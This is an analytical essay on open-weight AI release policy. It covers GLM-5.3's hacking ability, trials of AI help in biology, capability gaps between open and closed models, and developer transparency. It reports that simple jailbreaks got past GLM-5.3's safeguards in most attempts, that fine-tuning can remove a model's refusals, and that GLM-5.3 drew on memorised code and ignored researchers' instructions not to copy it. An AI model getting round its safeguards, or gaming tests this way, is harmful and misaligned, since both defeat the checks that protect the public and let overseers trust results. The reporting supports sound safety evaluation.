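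Amodei thinks open weights may make a dangerous model more dangerous, because the developer loses control of it. He supports tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, which is training a model on large quantities of another model's answers. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts targeted measures against unlawful copying. Amodei's third proposal, which bears most directly on release, is a legal requirement to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

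Amodei and the letter's signatories differ most clearly over whether wide access helps defenders. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many teams can find and repair weaknesses together. Amodei doubts that this holds in every field. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. More copies of the model would not shorten all of those steps. This is a good reason to judge each kind of danger separately, as DeepSeek does with its tiers, instead of assuming openness always favours one side.

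Amodei's compulsory tests would go further than the proposals of Eiras and colleagues, who leave safety practices to the developer. The tests would apply equally to closed models, which partly answers the complaint that regulators single out open ones. But Anthropic does not specify in its post which test result should block a release. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part. He hopes for limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten China too. Without that cooperation, an American law could delay American open-weight models while developers elsewhere published equally capable ones, which people could download and misuse instead.

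## Where the positions part and what the evidence shows

Amodei, DeepSeek, and Özcan and colleagues would all use tests of a model's abilities to decide whether its developer may publish the weights. Eiras et al. had few such tests to draw on in 2024. By late 2026 governments and companies had run many, but had learned more about hacking than about biology, and more about what models can do than about how criminals have used them.

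### How much danger open release adds

Eiras and colleagues make their boldest claims about risk in the longer version of the paper. They write that advanced open models "add little additional risk" in cybersecurity, and give two reasons. First, the most valuable attacks use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. These can sell for more than $100,000, but there was "no evidence to date" that AI could discover them. Second, attackers who rely on known flaws have to scan widely for computers that nobody has updated, and existing security systems detect such scans easily. The authors allow that future progress might change this assessment.

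AI can now find zero-days, which are software flaws the developer doesn't yet know about. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it first to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

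An open-weight model followed within months. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old.

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, then tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a working exploit for a given vulnerability. 证券时报's *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws in a web browser and confirmed in an isolated environment that the attack worked. Eiras and colleagues had said that this kind of evidence was missing.

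Anthropic's report needs outside support because the company sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and findings from three other organizations provide some. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

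In a separate test, Irregular's researchers also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training, which makes changes to the original easier to spot. This casts doubt on scores from benchmarks built from familiar code, but much less on the browser flaws, because nobody had published those for a model to memorise.

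The other half of the 2024 argument, that existing defences would catch attackers, is harder to check. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated networks have no active defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, so an attack that succeeds there might not get through a well-run company's security.

Tests also don't measure how much harm people have done. In June 2026, two months before GLM-5.3, researchers said that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs found in real use were not yet very good, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A lack of later reports of harm would also prove little, since nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own computer.

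Open release also helps defenders. Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai had argued smaller defenders should have such tools. Z.ai said that 100 security companies had built GLM models into their products and work by mid-September.

Open release now adds a serious hacking capability, but nobody has measured the added harm. To measure it, researchers could compare attackers using an open model with attackers using a safeguarded closed model or ordinary hacking tools, all against a defended network. Investigators of real attacks would also need to record which model the attackers used, when they can tell.

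The claim about biology has held up better so far. Eiras and colleagues wrote that AI "does little to elevate existing biosecurity risks", largely because attackers are not held back by a lack of information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

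The result is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely. The trial did not test what AI adds for trained biologists, who already have the laboratory skill that novices lack. A larger trial with the models of late 2026, including open ones without their safeguards, would be a much better guide to current risk.

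### Whether safeguards survive release

Z.ai described three layers of protection for GLM-5.3: filters that block abusive requests to its API, checks on a task's purpose while the model is working, and the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. 证券时报 reported Z.ai as saying that only the model's training still offers protection once the weights are public.

That remaining layer is weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Irregular saw no refusals in its 13 attack scenarios, although it used the official version of the model. The Securities Times (证券时报) defended Z.ai, pointing out that the model has safety mechanisms and that the company had used the two-week delay to assess and strengthen them. It carried no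 reply from Z.ai to Anthropic's figures.

In 2024 Eiras and colleagues expected the gap in safeguards between open and closed models to narrow, as attacks on closed models and safeguards for open ones both improved. The GLM-5.3 results are evidence against this, at least for hacking. But they cover only one open model and closed models from one company, Anthropic, which was testing its own product. An independent comparison of several open and closed models would test the forecast more fairly.

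A developer can also test what an attacker could achieve after removing all of a model's safeguards. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how they fine-tuned copies of the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. They trained one copy on biological tasks with access to a web browser and another on hacking challenges. Both performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models.

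OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results. They showed that gpt-oss was not capable enough to be very dangerous, but not that its safeguards would last. The same test on a model like GLM-5.3 could easily produce more worrying results.

The most promising way to protect a model lastingly is to keep dangerous knowledge out of it in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts on potentially dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then trained the models on such texts, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

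Filtering has limits, though. The models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. They were also much smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hacking may also be much harder to filter than biology. A model can lack most facts about pathogens and still be useful to nearly everyone, but the skills needed to find and exploit a software flaw overlap heavily with those of a good programmer.

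The evidence is already fairly clear that refusal training does not reliably survive release. It is still unclear whether filtering does. Answering that would require a large filtered model, independent teams with a realistic budget for attacking it, and tests in which the model can use search and other tools.

### Whether the mid term has ended

The ICML paper's case for open release applies only before what it calls the long term. Its implications for a model like GLM-5.3 therefore depend on whether AI has reached that stage.

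There is a good case that generative AI has moved past the mid term, in which capabilities grow predictably. AISI runs a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI counts the progress of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that April among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its tests began in 2023.

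The longer version equates the long term with AGI. It defines AGI broadly and does not require a system to match people at most tasks. On a plain reading, the leading models of late 2026 meet this definition.

The argument that the mid term has not ended is based on how developers reached today's capabilities. Eiras and colleagues had in mind that an advance such as a new AI paradigm would end it, but today's leading systems are still large language models, and much of their progress has come from more computing and more training. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Eiras and colleagues also expected agents to become more common in the mid term, so models' current ability to carry out long tasks does not by itself show that the period is over.

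The definition is hard to apply because it combines a cause with an effect. People can reasonably disagree about whether the recent training methods amount to a new paradigm. The effect is much clearer, at least in hacking, where models now do something the authors had seen no evidence of two years earlier. The effect should count for more in a decision about release, because the victim of an attack is no safer if the attacker's model has a familiar architecture. No benchmark can resolve the disagreement until the authors name a threshold, such as a model that can break into a defended network without help.

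The answer matters for open-weight models because they now follow closed ones closely. AISI measured the delay in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave the open-weight models GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and V4-Pro, from DeepSeek, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work for non-specialists to problems for experts with ten years' experience. For each model, AISI then looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases. It also ran the 32-step attack ten times with each model.

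CAISI made its own comparison in *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published by its parent agency, the US standards body NIST. The research organisation Epoch AI later placed GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber capability, as Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Tester | Open-weight model | What was compared | Closed model or models at a similar level | Delay |
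|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
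| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Leading closed models | 6–7 months |

AISI had previously measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its newer range of 4 to 7 months suggests that the gap has narrowed. The evidence for a lasting trend is modest because the new range is based on only two models, and AISI regards the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. Epoch AI's later figure shows no further narrowing. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it.

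Even a short delay can leave a significant gap in capability. In its full report on GLM-5.2, NIST found the model significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, and in AISI's simulation it stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps. But the best open-weight model changes quickly. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench within about five weeks of GLM-5.2's release, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.3 followed in August.

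The longer version's forecast of a narrowing gap was about safeguards, so these figures do not confirm it. But they weaken its argument that attackers would lose interest in old open models as better-monitored closed models surpassed them. An attacker can now wait a few months for an open model of similar ability, and may pay less to use it. AISI estimated that a full run of its network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

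Defenders can use the same few months to repair their systems if they have access to the best closed models. AISI describes the delay as preparation time. But the figures cover almost only hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to other fields.

### Whether open releases are transparent

GLM-5.3 shows the value of one kind of transparency, the outside scrutiny that Eiras and colleagues had predicted. Within about two months of its release, government institutes in two countries and at least two companies had published tests of it. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied remembered code after researchers had told it not to, which is useful for any business thinking of giving the model more freedom.

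Much less is known about how such models were made. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence but did not disclose its training data or methods, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article. The weights would get the highest rating on the paper's openness scale, and the training data would get the lowest.

Researchers at the software company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without permission, Axios reported. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. With the training data, outsiders could investigate the accusation properly. They could also check which test questions a model was trained on, instead of inferring this from its answers as Irregular did.

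*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares companies more broadly, scoring developers out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect the new criteria and companies added to the index. Developers were particularly secretive about training data, computing and the effects of their models after release.

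Publishing weights did not guarantee a good score. IBM, which releases open-weight models, came first with 95, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are far better known, scored much lower. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

The index rates companies, so it cannot show exactly which parts of each model are public. Repeating the paper's survey of 40 models would show this, especially if the authors chose the new sample by how much people use each model.
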